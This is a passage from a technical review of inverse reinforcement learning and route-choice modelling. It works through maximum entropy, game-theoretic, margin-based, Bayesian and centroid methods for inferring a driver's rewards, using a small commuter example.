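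For car trips, the effect was much smaller. Tran, Mai and Hoang (2025), in *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*, used 1,832 loop-free trips in Borlänge, Sweden, and capped routes at 106 road segments, the length of the longest trip. Unseen trips became about 5% more probable, and computing time rose about fiftyfold. By the same calculation, the uncapped model had put at most about 5% of its probability on routes longer than the cap. But the average trip had about 20 segments, so the capped model could still circle a good deal, and these results don't show how much it did.

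The cap also affects the fitted preferences. When Oyama raised it from 1.25 to 2 times the most direct route, in a model that also recorded greenery, the weight on distance changed from −0.265 to −0.284. The tightest cap, set from the training data alone, excluded an average of 22% of the unseen walks, so the model would have given them zero probability.

### Overlapping routes

Counting paths causes trouble even without loops. Maximum entropy treats the three equally good routes from the earlier example as equally likely, even if each is ten miles long and routes 1 and 2 differ only in the last mile. Many people would see routes 1 and 2 as variants of one route and expect route 3 to get closer to half the trips, as it does in the turn-by-turn model.

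*Spectral analysis of the logit mapping and implications for stochastic user equilibrium* (2026) traces the problem to the assumption of independent errors. If a driver likes route 1 for a reason the features miss, she probably likes route 2 for the same reason. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) points out that the overlap also distorts predictions about changes to the network. If roadworks close the last mile of route 1, the model divides route 1's trips equally between routes 2 and 3, though most of those drivers would presumably switch to route 2.

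A common correction is the path-size term, which *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) uses for cyclists. Each stretch of a route contributes its share of the route's length divided by the number of routes that use that stretch, and the route's score is the sum of these contributions. Route 3 scores 1. Routes 1 and 2 each score 0.9/2 + 0.1 = 0.55. In the simplest version, these scores multiply the exponential weights, so route 3 gets 48% of the trips and the others get 26% each. The scores act as a reference distribution like the one described earlier, but set by a rule. But someone has to list the routes first, and the scores depend on that list.

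Other corrections keep the recursion, so they don't need a list. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion and Its Application to Transportation* (2020) subtracts a penalty at each junction proportional to the logarithm of the number of ways out. If the constant is 1, route 3 gets exactly half the trips in this example. The same penalty would divide each loop's weight at the three-loop junction by four, the number of ways out, so the sum would be finite for any positive cost.

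Nested recursive logit lets the size of the random errors vary from road to road, so similar routes can have correlated errors. In Oyama's study of walkers, it made unseen walks about 1.08 times as probable on average, compared with 1.33 times for the cap.

A more radical alternative models the traffic on each road instead of the probability of each path. Fosgerau, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data*, assume that a traveller chooses what share of her trips uses each road. She minimises the total cost plus a penalty for each road. The penalty rises faster and faster as the road's share grows, which encourages her to spread her trips out. Routes that share a road add to the same penalty on it, so the model needs no separate correction for overlap.

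If every road has a positive cost, the road-share model's solution contains no loops, because removing a loop lowers the total cost and the traveller still arrives. The model's spreading penalty barely changes when a road's share is close to zero, so sending a small share around a loop brings no gain to offset its cost. Maximum entropy does put some probability on loops, because entropy rises so steeply from zero that the gain from adding a little probability outweighs any finite cost.

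This model can rule out roads that somebody took, which would make the likelihood of that trip zero. Fosgerau and colleagues therefore fit it by matching expected road use instead of maximising likelihood. *Convex Duality in Perturbed Utility Route Choice* (2026) describes another option, a "Fenchel–Young" loss that stays well defined in such cases.

Even a loop-free model of road shares leaves some ambiguity about paths. Tran, Bui and Mai note that different combinations of routes can produce the same traffic, as the first two commuters' routes do. When Fosgerau and colleagues simulate individual trips, they choose each road with probability equal to its share of the traffic leaving the junction. For either of the first two commuters, that method would produce the third commuter's mix of routes.

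## The view that the learner should guard against the worst case

A learner that matches the driver's feature counts earns the same reward as she does, whatever weights she gives the features. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire pointed out that the learner's performance is therefore close to the driver's, whether she drives well or badly. If she drives poorly by her own standards, so does every learner that matches her counts, including the one with the highest entropy.

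Syed and Schapire therefore drop the requirement that the learner match the driver's feature counts. Their learner looks for the policy that beats the driver by the largest margin under the reward weights least favourable to that policy.

### A game over the weights

The designer first has to say whether each feature is good or bad. Bad features enter as negative counts, so fewer interstate miles means a higher value. All the weights are then zero or positive, and Syed and Schapire scale them to add up to one. With F for the learner's feature expectations and f̃ for the driver's, the learner solves

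v = max over policies of min over θ of (θ · F − θ · f̃)

This is a zero-sum game. The learner picks a policy, or a mixture of policies, and an opponent picks the weights that make the learner score worst compared with the driver.

The value v is never negative, because the learner can match the driver's feature counts, which makes the difference exactly zero. This also follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which v stays the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The learner can then plan the best policy for those weights, which must do at least as well as the driver. If some policy beats her on every feature, v is positive, and the learner outperforms her whatever the true weights are.

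### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

Syed and Schapire solve the game with an algorithm that Freund and Schapire had developed for games too large to write down:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Ask a planner for the best policy under the current weights.
3. Work out how far this policy is ahead of the driver on each feature. Shrink all the weights, but shrink a weight more if the policy is further ahead on its feature. Then rescale them to add up to one.
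4. Go back to step 2, and stop after T rounds. The result is a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random, each with probability 1/T.

Step 3 scales a policy's lead d on a feature to between −2 and 2, then multiplies that feature's weight by β^((d + 2)/4), where β = 1/(1 + √(2 log k / T)) for k features. This shifts weight towards the features on which the learner is doing badly, so the next policy has to do better on them.

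If the planner and the driver's averages are exact, the learner's reward is at least the driver's plus v − ε after

T ≥ 81 log k / (2(ε(1 − γ))²)

rounds. For 22 features and a tolerance of a tenth of the highest conceivable total reward, that is about 12,500 rounds. Doubling the number of features raises it to only about 15,300, whereas it would more than double Abbeel and Ng's limit. When the averages come from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability. Syed and Schapire's formula for the number of demonstrations is also lower by a factor of k, but they believe the same analysis would apply to Abbeel and Ng's method.

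### What the signs do on the three routes

Suppose the designer knows that interstate miles and bridges are both bad. Dividing miles by 100 and bridges by 10 puts the features on the same scale:

| | Interstate | Bridges |
|---|---|---|
| A: local streets | 0 | 0 |
| B: interstate and a bridge | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| C: circles on the interstate | −1 | −1 |
| Driver's average | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Route A is best under any weights the opponent can choose, so the planner returns A in every round and v is 0.05. The learner never circles, but its path distribution is not feasible, because it averages no interstate miles while the driver averages 5.

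But the driver's trips did not affect the learner's choice. It would still choose A if she had taken B or C every day. If the designer had said that interstate miles and bridges were both good, the learner would drive in circles on every trip.

The ambiguity returns when one feature is good and the other is bad, as when the driver likes interstate miles and dislikes bridges. On these three routes, a lead on one feature always comes with an equal deficit on the other, so v is zero and only exact matches achieve it. In each round that the planner returns A, the learner is 0.05 behind on interstate miles and 0.05 ahead on avoiding bridges. The weights shift slightly towards the interstate until the planner returns C, which is 0.95 ahead on miles and 0.95 behind on avoiding bridges. One round of C offsets nineteen rounds of A, so the mixture approaches 95% A and 5% C, the same circling mixture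 that the projection method found.

If the designer doesn't know a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including the feature twice, once with each sign. They note that doing this for every feature makes v zero, so the learner goes back to mimicking the expert. On the three routes, the learner would again approach the circling mixture.

Knowing the signs is more useful when the features involve a real trade-off. Suppose the designer records interstate miles and miles on other roads, and knows that both are bad. Route A has 8 miles on other roads, B has 2 and C has 4. The driver splits her trips evenly between A and B, so she averages 5 miles of each kind. Any policy that reduces one kind adds to the other, and her even split is the only policy that does as well as she does on both.

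Wrong or missing features can also turn the promised improvement into a loss. The driver takes B on half her trips, perhaps for a reason nobody recorded. Suppose that on those trips she has an errand along route B that is worth 20 to her. With weights of −1 per interstate mile and −5 per bridge, B is worth 20 − 15 = 5 on those trips and −15 on the others, while A is always worth 0. She chooses the better route each time and averages 2.5 a trip. A learner that always takes A appears to beat her by 7.5 a trip on the recorded features, but actually does worse by 2.5.

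### The driving experiment

Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with the projection method in a driving simulator modelled on Abbeel and Ng's. The three features encoded that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. One demonstrator drove as fast as possible and ignored collisions, while the other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road count per second |
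|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, zeros replace the demonstrator's averages, so the learner maximises its own worst-case reward. The result is the same as with the bad demonstrator, which suggests that the signs alone were enough for the learner to reach it.

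After watching the fast demonstrator, the learner crashed every two seconds, while the learner without a demonstrator never crashed. The reward might depend only on speed, so a learner that must never do worse than the demonstrator has to drive as fast as she does.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more recent example of the same idea, in which a learner picks a driving policy from highway footage. The expert and a learner that copies the expert both earn 0.9α, while the policy chosen to guard against the worst case earns α, where α is a constant. According to the paper, this policy does better because it uses prior knowledge about the reward, and it ignores the expert to some extent.

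### Maximum margin planning

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) also optimise against a worst case, but they want the learner to imitate the demonstrations. Their opponent picks a rival path instead of the weights. The learner looks for weights under which each demonstrated path beats every rival by a margin that grows with how much the rival differs from it.

Write ζ̃ᵢ for demonstration i and Lᵢ(ζ) for the difference between path ζ and that demonstration. In Ratliff and colleagues' basic version, this is the number of states on ζ that the teacher didn't visit. The method minimises

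(λ/2) ‖θ‖² + average of sᵢ

subject to

θ · f(ζ̃ᵢ) + sᵢ ≥ θ · f(ζ) + Lᵢ(ζ) for every path ζ

The slack sᵢ measures how far demonstration i falls short of the required margin. The first term keeps the weights small. Without it or something similar, multiplying all the weights by a large number could turn any tiny advantage into a big margin.

There are too many paths to check each constraint, but only the most threatening rival matters. A planner can find it by adding a bonus for every state the teacher avoided and then looking for the best path. The weights then move in the direction

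f(ζ̃ᵢ) − f(rival)

with a small pull towards zero. Maximum entropy uses almost the same update, but subtracts the average counts over all paths, while margin planning subtracts the counts of a single path. The bonuses make training harder than the real task, so a learner that copes with them should do better once they are gone.

### Why B never wins

As shown earlier, no weights on interstate miles and bridges make B strictly the best route. For margin planning, this is a serious problem.

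Let r be B's reward relative to A's, so that C's is 10r. Suppose first that the margin is 1 for every rival route and that r is between −1 and 0. The slack is 1 + r on the days the driver takes A and 1 − r on the days she takes B. She takes each half the time, so the average slack is 1 for any r in this range, and the penalty on large weights sets both weights to zero. All three routes then tie, and the planner might return any of them, including C.

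Letting the margin grow with the difference helps with C. If the margin between C and each of the other routes must be 10, and λ is small, the best value is r = −1. The rewards are then 0 for A, −1 for B and −10 for C. The learner no longer circles, but it takes A on every trip.

In their maximum entropy paper, Ziebart and colleagues object that margin planning has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They say this is common when the demonstrator is imperfect or the model is incomplete. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (2022), Ziebart and different co-authors add that enough noise in the demonstrations can push all the weights to zero, as in the equal-margin case above.

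Ratliff and colleagues had anticipated some of this. Slack lets the method produce an answer even when no weights satisfy all the constraints. A designer can pull the weights towards a prior guess instead of zero, or require the penalty for one kind of terrain to be at least twice that for another. They also point out, fairly, that feature matching relies on a strong assumption of its own, that the learner can match the expert under every linear reward at once. Margin planning doesn't assume that the teacher is maximising any real reward. But slack only measures the failure to explain the driver's trips on B. The learner still can't reproduce the driver's behaviour, because its planner returns one best path and the driver alternates between paths.

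Margin planning is practical, though, because each update needs only one call to a fast route-finding algorithm such as A\* or Dijkstra's, and it works for demonstrations from many maps with different destinations. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes it as inherently more scalable than its rivals for this reason, but also says that it copes poorly with real-world noise and has lost favour to probabilistic methods. The paper's own method becomes margin planning, with the margins absorbed into the rewards, if it follows the best route from the start instead of first considering every path for some steps.

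Ratliff and colleagues tested their method on demonstrations that suited it. In one experiment, they gave the learner a single example path on a satellite image and tested it on a different part of the map. It learned to stay on roads from an example that followed the road, and to stay hidden from one that kept to the trees. In another experiment, which used laser scans from a helicopter, the learned routes often matched the teacher's, and those that didn't still avoided buildings and grass.

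They also trained a classifier to predict the teacher's next step. It was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its routes were poor. This isn't surprising, because even at 85% the chance of getting twenty independent steps right is about 4%. Planning whole routes is better here, but each teacher had one clear purpose, so the experiments don't show how the method handles people who vary their routes.

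### Learning to beat the demonstrator

More recent methods for outperforming a demonstrator also rely on information beyond the demonstrations. One family uses rankings. T-REX, from 2019, fits a reward that scores better demonstrations above worse ones, then optimises it. D-REX, from 2020, generates the ranking automatically by assuming that noisier behaviour is worse. Kim and colleagues note that the theory behind these methods gives conditions for improving on the demonstrations, but doesn't guarantee that the methods recover the rewards that make the ideal policy optimal. The methods also need strict preferences, so they can't use two demonstrators who are equally good overall but specialise in different tasks.

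Another family of methods keeps Syed and Schapire's assumption that the sign of each feature's weight is known, but compares the learner with individual demonstrations instead of their average. Suppose a driver makes two trips that each take 20 minutes with a $2 toll, and one that takes 50 minutes with an $8 toll. Her averages are 30 minutes and $4. A learner that takes 25 minutes and pays $3 beats both averages, but it is slower and more expensive than two of her three trips.

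Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, aim to beat every demonstration on every feature. If the learner succeeds, it has a lower cost than each demonstrator under any weights with the right signs, even if the weights differ from one demonstration to the next. This is often impossible, so they minimise how far the learner falls short, which they call subdominance. For cost feature k, the shortfall against one demonstration is

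max(0, αₖ(learner's count − demonstrated count) + 1)

where αₖ is a positive number that the method learns. The shortfall is zero once the learner's count is lower by at least 1/αₖ. Poor demonstrations are easy to beat by that much, so they stop affecting the result. With maximum entropy, by contrast, they still pull on the averages.

They tested this on 20 people moving a computer cursor to a target, with 300 tasks each. The features were squared position, velocity and acceleration along two axes. On new tasks, their learner beat 78% of the human movements on every feature. The best trajectory under weights learned by maximum entropy beat 50%, and at most 72% after they removed slow movements from the training data. This is a good result for noisy human data, but the method assumes that lower is better on all six features. On the three routes, if interstate miles and bridges are both bad,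 the method would choose A, as Syed and Schapire's does.

*Superhuman Fairness* (2023) extends subdominance to classifiers that must balance accuracy and fairness. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) apply it to deep reinforcement learning, training the policy without first fitting a reward. They argue that people often settle for behaviour that is good enough, so a learner should aim to be acceptable to the demonstrator. The learner is guaranteed to be acceptable if it beats her on every feature, but not if it only beats her average.

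Shah and colleagues show what can go wrong with a single learned reward. When balancing a pole on a moving cart, T-REX kept the pole up almost perfectly but moved the cart sideways far more than the demonstrators had. On each of five simulated tasks with computer-generated demonstrations, at least one version of Shah and colleagues' method beat the average demonstration, though a variant of T-REX did much better on one of them.

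Learning from human demonstrations was harder. In a lunar landing game, the people averaged 173. Only one of the five versions of Shah and colleagues' method beat them, with a score of 193. The other four scored between −487 and 6, and all five competing methods had negative scores.

If the task has a clear goal, knowing the goal can be enough. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) consider people who control a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along one axis at a time. Their learner uses the demonstrations to estimate how close each situation is to completing the task, and scores it accordingly. When its own attempts pass through unfamiliar situations between familiar ones, it estimates scores for those too. It can then move along several axes at once. On a real arm, it picked up an object in 12 seconds, while a learner that copied the human's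 actions took 100.

This works because the person's slowness came from the joystick and finishing sooner was better. A driver who takes the longer route B may not want a faster one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a specific goal state to measure progress towards.

None of these methods handles the case where the driver has an errand that the learner doesn't know about. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) study this kind of problem in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*. In their simulated tasks, methods that ignored the hidden factors failed to learn any meaningful behaviour. Their two new algorithms use causal reasoning to decide which observations the learner should rely on, and they sometimes outperformed the expert. But the algorithms require knowing how the hidden factors affect what the expert does, so somebody would still have to realise that errands matter to the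 driver's choices.

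## The view that every fitting reward should be kept

A learner can use maximum entropy or another principle to choose a distribution over routes. That distribution can predict the driver's trips on these roads, but it doesn't determine what she values, because many rewards lead to the same trips. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the simple example of an agent that may move from A to B because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

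This matters mainly when the roads change, since either reward produces the same driving on the current roads. Cao and colleagues point out that to predict how people will behave in a changed environment, we need the rewards they actually face, not just a reward that reproduces their past choices. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who made a similar argument about economic models in 1976.

### Zero, scale and shaping

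A reward of zero everywhere fits any driver the learner assumes is optimal. Kim and colleagues exclude it by requiring rewards to be non-negative and add up to one, but this still allows the same reward for every state and action. The maximum entropy model rules out a zero reward for the commuter, because she doesn't take her four routes equally often.

Doubling every reward makes a maximum entropy driver more consistent, but the learner can compensate by assuming her choices are noisier. If a route's probability is proportional to exp(reward/λ), where λ is the amount of noise, then doubling both the reward and λ leaves every probability the same.

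Shaping is harder to spot. Suppose the commuter pays a penalty of 2 for heading to the lake and gets a bonus of 2 for leaving it. All four of her routes pass the lake once, so the two always cancel. More generally, we can assign any number Φ(s) to each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Without discounting, the total added along a path is

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = Φ(end) − Φ(start)

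which is the same for every route between the same two points. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that such terms never change which behaviour is optimal, and Gleave and Toyer prove the same for maximum causal entropy policies.

Tran and colleagues warn that adding a constant to the reward for every step is safe only when something controls the length of the trip, such as a fixed number of steps. Routes across a city vary in length, so a bonus for every road segment would favour long routes, and a big enough bonus would reward the driver for circling.

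### All the rewards that fit a policy

For the maximum entropy model, Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward that fits a known policy. In soft value iteration, the probability of an action is exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), where Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

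where π is the policy. The learner knows π but not V, the value of being in each state. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be anything. Whatever values the learner picks, the formula returns a reward that produces the observed policy, and no other rewards do.

With n states and k actions in each, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one value per state. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved essentially the same result in 2002. The policy can't determine these values because it depends only on differences between the actions available in the same state, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains.

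The commuter's maximum entropy distribution makes a good example. She takes the interstate with probability 0.4 and then the bridge with probability 0.2, whichever road she arrived by. We can therefore treat the lake as one state, which leaves two states where she has a choice, home and the lake. With no discounting, λ = 1 and a value of zero at the office, the formula gives

r(interstate) = log 0.4 + V(home) − V(lake)

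r(bridge) = log 0.2 + V(lake)

The streets and the shore road have the same formulas with 0.6 and 0.8. Here are three of the infinitely many rewards that fit:

| | Zero baseline | Log probabilities | Valuable lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(home) | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| V(lake) | 0.22 | 0 | 2 |
| Interstate | −0.41 | −0.92 | −2.18 |
| Streets | 0 | −0.51 | −1.78 |
| Bridge | −1.39 | −1.61 | 0.39 |
| Shore road | 0 | −0.22 | 1.78 |

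In every column, the interstate is about 0.4 worse than the streets and the bridge is about 1.4 worse than the shore road. Her behaviour reveals only those two differences, so we can't tell from it whether she enjoys crossing the bridge, which has a positive reward in the last column.

The zero baseline is the reward that maximum entropy found earlier from interstate miles and bridges. A learner with only those two features would never find the other columns, because it can't give the streets or the shore road any reward. The features remove the ambiguity here only because the designer assumed that nothing else matters.

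### A closed bridge

If the city closes the bridge, everyone at the lake has to take the shore road. All three rewards still predict that 40% of trips will use the interstate, because every route still passes the lake and so the lake's value cancels.

But suppose the city also diverts drivers on the streets straight to the office, so that they no longer reach the lake. The diversion adds no reward of its own. The commuter now has two routes:

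| Reward | Interstate, then shore road | Streets, then diversion | Predicted share on the streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | −0.41 | 0 | 60% |
| Log probabilities | −1.14 | −0.51 | 65% |
| Valuable lake | −0.41 | −1.78 | 20% |

In the "valuable lake" reward, drivers on the streets still incur the penalty for heading to the lake but no longer receive the bonus for leaving it. In general, the streets beat the other route by 0.63 − V(lake). Since V(lake) can be any number, the feasible rewards allow any prediction between 0% and 100%.

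Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping terms would also cancel on the new map, because they depend on where each street leads. But the learner can't tell whether a penalty is such a term. The streets on the old map always led to the lake, so the record doesn't show whether the penalty belongs to the street or to the lake.

The problem would be worse for a newly built road. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, besides applying shaping, the learner can change the reward freely wherever the expert never goes. The record would give no information about the new road unless it shared features with the old ones.

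People's beliefs also make their rewards harder to infer. A commuter who avoids the bridge may dislike bridges or expect a traffic jam. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that behaviour alone does not identify the reward, the discount factor, or what people believe will happen next. Sometimes we can reasonably assume the reward and infer the beliefs instead. The paper's example is a player serving in a game, who presumably gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing.

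Many researchers deal with the ambiguity by adopting a convention. Economists often set the reward of one option in each state to zero, as the zero baseline does. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares rule that gives more weight to states and actions the expert visits often. They note that this selects a representative from the compatible rewards and doesn't rule out the others. A convention is fine for describing behaviour on the old map, but the zero baseline and the log probabilities give different results for the diversion, and neither convention is based on what the driver wants.

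### Keeping the set until a decision

The alternative is for the learner to keep every feasible reward and choose among them only when it has to act. It can then see which decisions depend on the ambiguity. If the city closes the bridge and does nothing else, the same route is best under every feasible reward, so the learner doesn't need to choose among them. With the diversion, the best route depends on the reward, and the best move may be to ask the driver which route she would prefer. Gleave and Toyer note that such questions can avoid the ambiguity but require more work from the person answering.

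When the learner can't ask, it needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Shehab and colleagues report that recent research has moved towards learning the whole set of these rewards, but that there is generally no consensus on how to choose from it. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts the existing rules by how they treat loss, which is how far a plan falls short of the best plan under a given reward.

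Best-case methods pick any fitting reward and plan for it, which works well if that reward happens to be the true one. Lazzati and Metelli put the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues in this group. Worst-case methods minimise the largest loss that any fitting reward could produce. Average-case methods minimise a weighted average of the loss across the fitting rewards.

These rules can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the learner has to plan trips on the map with the diversion, and the designer is willing to assume that V(lake) lies between −1 and 3:

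| Method | Plan |
|---|---|
| Best case, with the zero baseline | Always the streets |
| Best case, with the valuable lake | Always the interstate |
| Worst case | Streets on 41% of trips, interstate on 59% |
| Average case, all values equally likely | Always the interstate |

The mixed plan limits the expected loss to 0.97 per trip, whatever the true value of V(lake). Always taking the interstate could lose 1.63, and always taking the streets could lose 2.37. But the average-case method takes the interstate every time, because V(lake) averages 1 over this range, and at that value the interstate is better by 0.37.

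The worst-case method depends heavily on the range. If V(lake) could be any number, every plan would have an unlimited worst-case loss and the method would have no reason to prefer one plan to another. Lazzati and Metelli construct a similar case, and they note that the usual remedy, limiting every reward to between −1 and 1, introduces a bias that nobody has worked out. They also object that worst-case plans can be too cautious and are generally hard to compute. (Syed and Schapire's game guards against the worst weights too, but it compares the learner with the driver instead of with the best possible plan.)

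### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The best-known average-case method is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007. The designer starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible reward before the learner sees any trips. The learner multiplies each reward's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability of the recorded trips if that reward were the true one. It then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior, a probability for each reward given the trips.

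The likelihood requires a model of how people choose. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q\*(s, a)/β), where β is the amount of noise and Q\* is the total reward from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. The driver may make a mistake at this junction, but she evaluates her options as if she will make no mistakes later.

More trips help only up to a point. All the feasible rewards give the recorded trips the same probability, so the data never change their weights relative to each other. With unlimited data, the posterior is the prior restricted to the feasible set. If the designer initially thought V(lake) was equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 3, a million trips on the old map would not change that opinion.

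A plan's expected reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for individual actions, so averaging it over many reward functions gives the same result as using the average reward function. The plan with the lowest average loss under the posterior is therefore the best plan for the average reward. Finding the posterior is harder than acting on it. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that the method was difficult to scale and had worked only in relatively simple environments.

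### Is a uniform prior neutral?

Lazzati and Metelli argue that treating every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely isn't a neutral choice for a designer with no information, because it makes some behaviours more likely than others.

Their example has two states, X and Y. In X, the agent can stay or move to Y. In Y, it has two actions that earn separate rewards, but it stays in Y either way. There are four deterministic policies, so a neutral prior would presumably make each optimal a quarter of the time.

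One policy stays in X and would choose action 1 in Y. If the agent cares about the distant future nearly as much as the present, this policy is optimal when staying in X gives a higher reward than action 1, and action 1 gives a higher reward than action 2. The three rewards are independent random numbers whose six possible orders are equally likely, so this happens a sixth of the time. Lazzati and Metelli get the same answer by integration, as a volume of 8/3 out of 16.

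It's debatable whether this is a bias. Y offers two chances of a high reward and X offers only one way to stay, so leaving X is the better choice under two-thirds of these rewards. A designer who knows the map therefore has some reason to expect an agent to leave. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that for optimal agents the unevenness disappears on average if the designer draws the map at random, which suggests that it comes from the particular map. Their example does show that a designer can't be neutral about both rewards and policies at the same time.

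### The centroid reward

Lazzati and Metelli choose to be neutral about policies. They limit the value of each state and how far each action can fall short of the best one, rather than the rewards themselves. A uniform prior over the rewards within these limits gives equal weight to every deterministic policy or, in the noisy models, to every policy that assigns each action at least some minimum probability.

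The average of the feasible rewards under this prior is the centroid. It has a simple formula for each model of the expert:

- If the expert is optimal, the centroid is 1 for the actions she takes and 0 for the other actions in the states she visits.
- If she follows the maximum entropy model, it is log π(a | s).
- If she follows Ramachandran and Amir's model, it is log π(a | s) minus the logarithm of her most likely action's probability in that state.

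For the commuter, the maximum entropy formula gives the "log probabilities" column and Ramachandran and Amir's model gives the "zero baseline". Both favour the streets when the map includes the diversion.

Computing the centroid requires no planning and can take few demonstrations. Suppose an optimal expert visits ten states, and the rarest of them appears in a fifth of her demonstrations. By Lazzati and Metelli's bound, 27 demonstrations are then enough to find the exact centroid with 95% confidence, provided that each has at least as many steps as the environment has states.

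The experiments used 10 by 10 grids, where an agent could move in four directions or stay put. In the new environment, the controls worked backwards, so "left" moved the agent right. Some simulations also blocked off cells. The centroid's plans closely resembled those of a learner designed to copy the expert's visits to each state and action. The main difference was that the centroid gave all the visited states equal importance, while the copying learner concentrated on the ones the expert visited most.

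These simulations show what the method does, but they don't measure how well its results match what the expert wanted. In one, the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The centroid rewards pressing "right" in those cells, even when reversed controls make that button move the agent left. That would be correct if the expert cared about the button, but she more likely cared about where it took her.

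Road networks have a similar problem. A driver on a stretch of interstate with no exits has only one option, so she takes it with probability 1, and its log-probability is 0. Under the maximum entropy centroid, a hundred miles without a junction would therefore carry no penalty. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers had considered the same log-probability reward and shown that it could fail in new environments. They defend it by arguing that it minimises average loss when the learner has no other information.

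But that average still needs a prior. Lazzati and Metelli's prior changes with the environment and the model of behaviour, which they admit may seem odd. They describe it as a mathematical tool, not a claim about how likely different rewards are. It may also stop being neutral in the new environment, where the learner has to use it. In the commuter's case, their maximum entropy prior is symmetric around a value of zero at the lake, whereas the range from −1 to 3 was centred on 1. The learner takes the streets under one and the interstate under the other, and it could not learn which is right from any number of trips on the old map.

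### Shrinking the set with imperfect demonstrators

A smaller set of rewards to choose from would be better. Kim and colleagues shrink the set by combining several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. As before, the designer limits how far each demonstrator can be from optimal, and a reward stays in the set only if, under that reward, every demonstrator is within the limit set for them.

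A new demonstrator helps most by ruling out rewards that the others do not. Kim and colleagues prove that the set of fitting rewards can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. The result holds if, under each badly wrong reward, at least one demonstrator would be further from optimal than her limit allows.

They tested this on 20 by 20 grids with 20 portals that offered shortcuts or detours. Each demonstrator knew the right action at one portal and ignored the rest. They measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

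| | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' method | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy hardly improved because it fits a reward to everyone's combined behaviour, and nearly everyone ignored any given portal.

In another experiment, a small language model learned to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to simple tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one of the tools. With all five demonstrators, the model scored the correct answer above a near miss 75% of the time, up from 64% with one. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, worse than chance.

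The set still contains the constant reward, so this method needs a selection principle too. To get these results, Kim and colleagues picked the reward that put the demonstrators furthest ahead of a poor baseline policy, such as acting at random. The method also depends on the limits the designer chooses. If she sets one too low, the true reward may drop out of the set, and if she sets them all too high, the set barely shrinks. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild limits and gradually tightening them while checking performance.

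### What other environments reveal

Watching the same person in a different environment can settle what more trips in the old one can't. On the map with the diversion, the commuter's odds of taking the streets reveal V(lake) directly. If she takes them on 60% of trips, then

0.63 − V(lake) = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

so V(lake) is 0.22 and the zero baseline is correct. V(home) remains unknown, but it only adds the same amount to every trip from home.

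Cao and colleagues prove a general version for maximum entropy agents. Observing an agent in two environments identifies its reward up to a constant, as long as the actions' effects differ enough between the environments. Observing two people with the same reward but different discount factors can also be enough. Some changes to the environment don't help, however. Closing the bridge without the diversion would reveal nothing about V(lake), because every feasible reward leads to the same behaviour there. If the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the estimated reward.

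Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which it observes demonstrations. A robotics lab, for instance, can easily change the weight of an object, but each demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time. Their learner first tries each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

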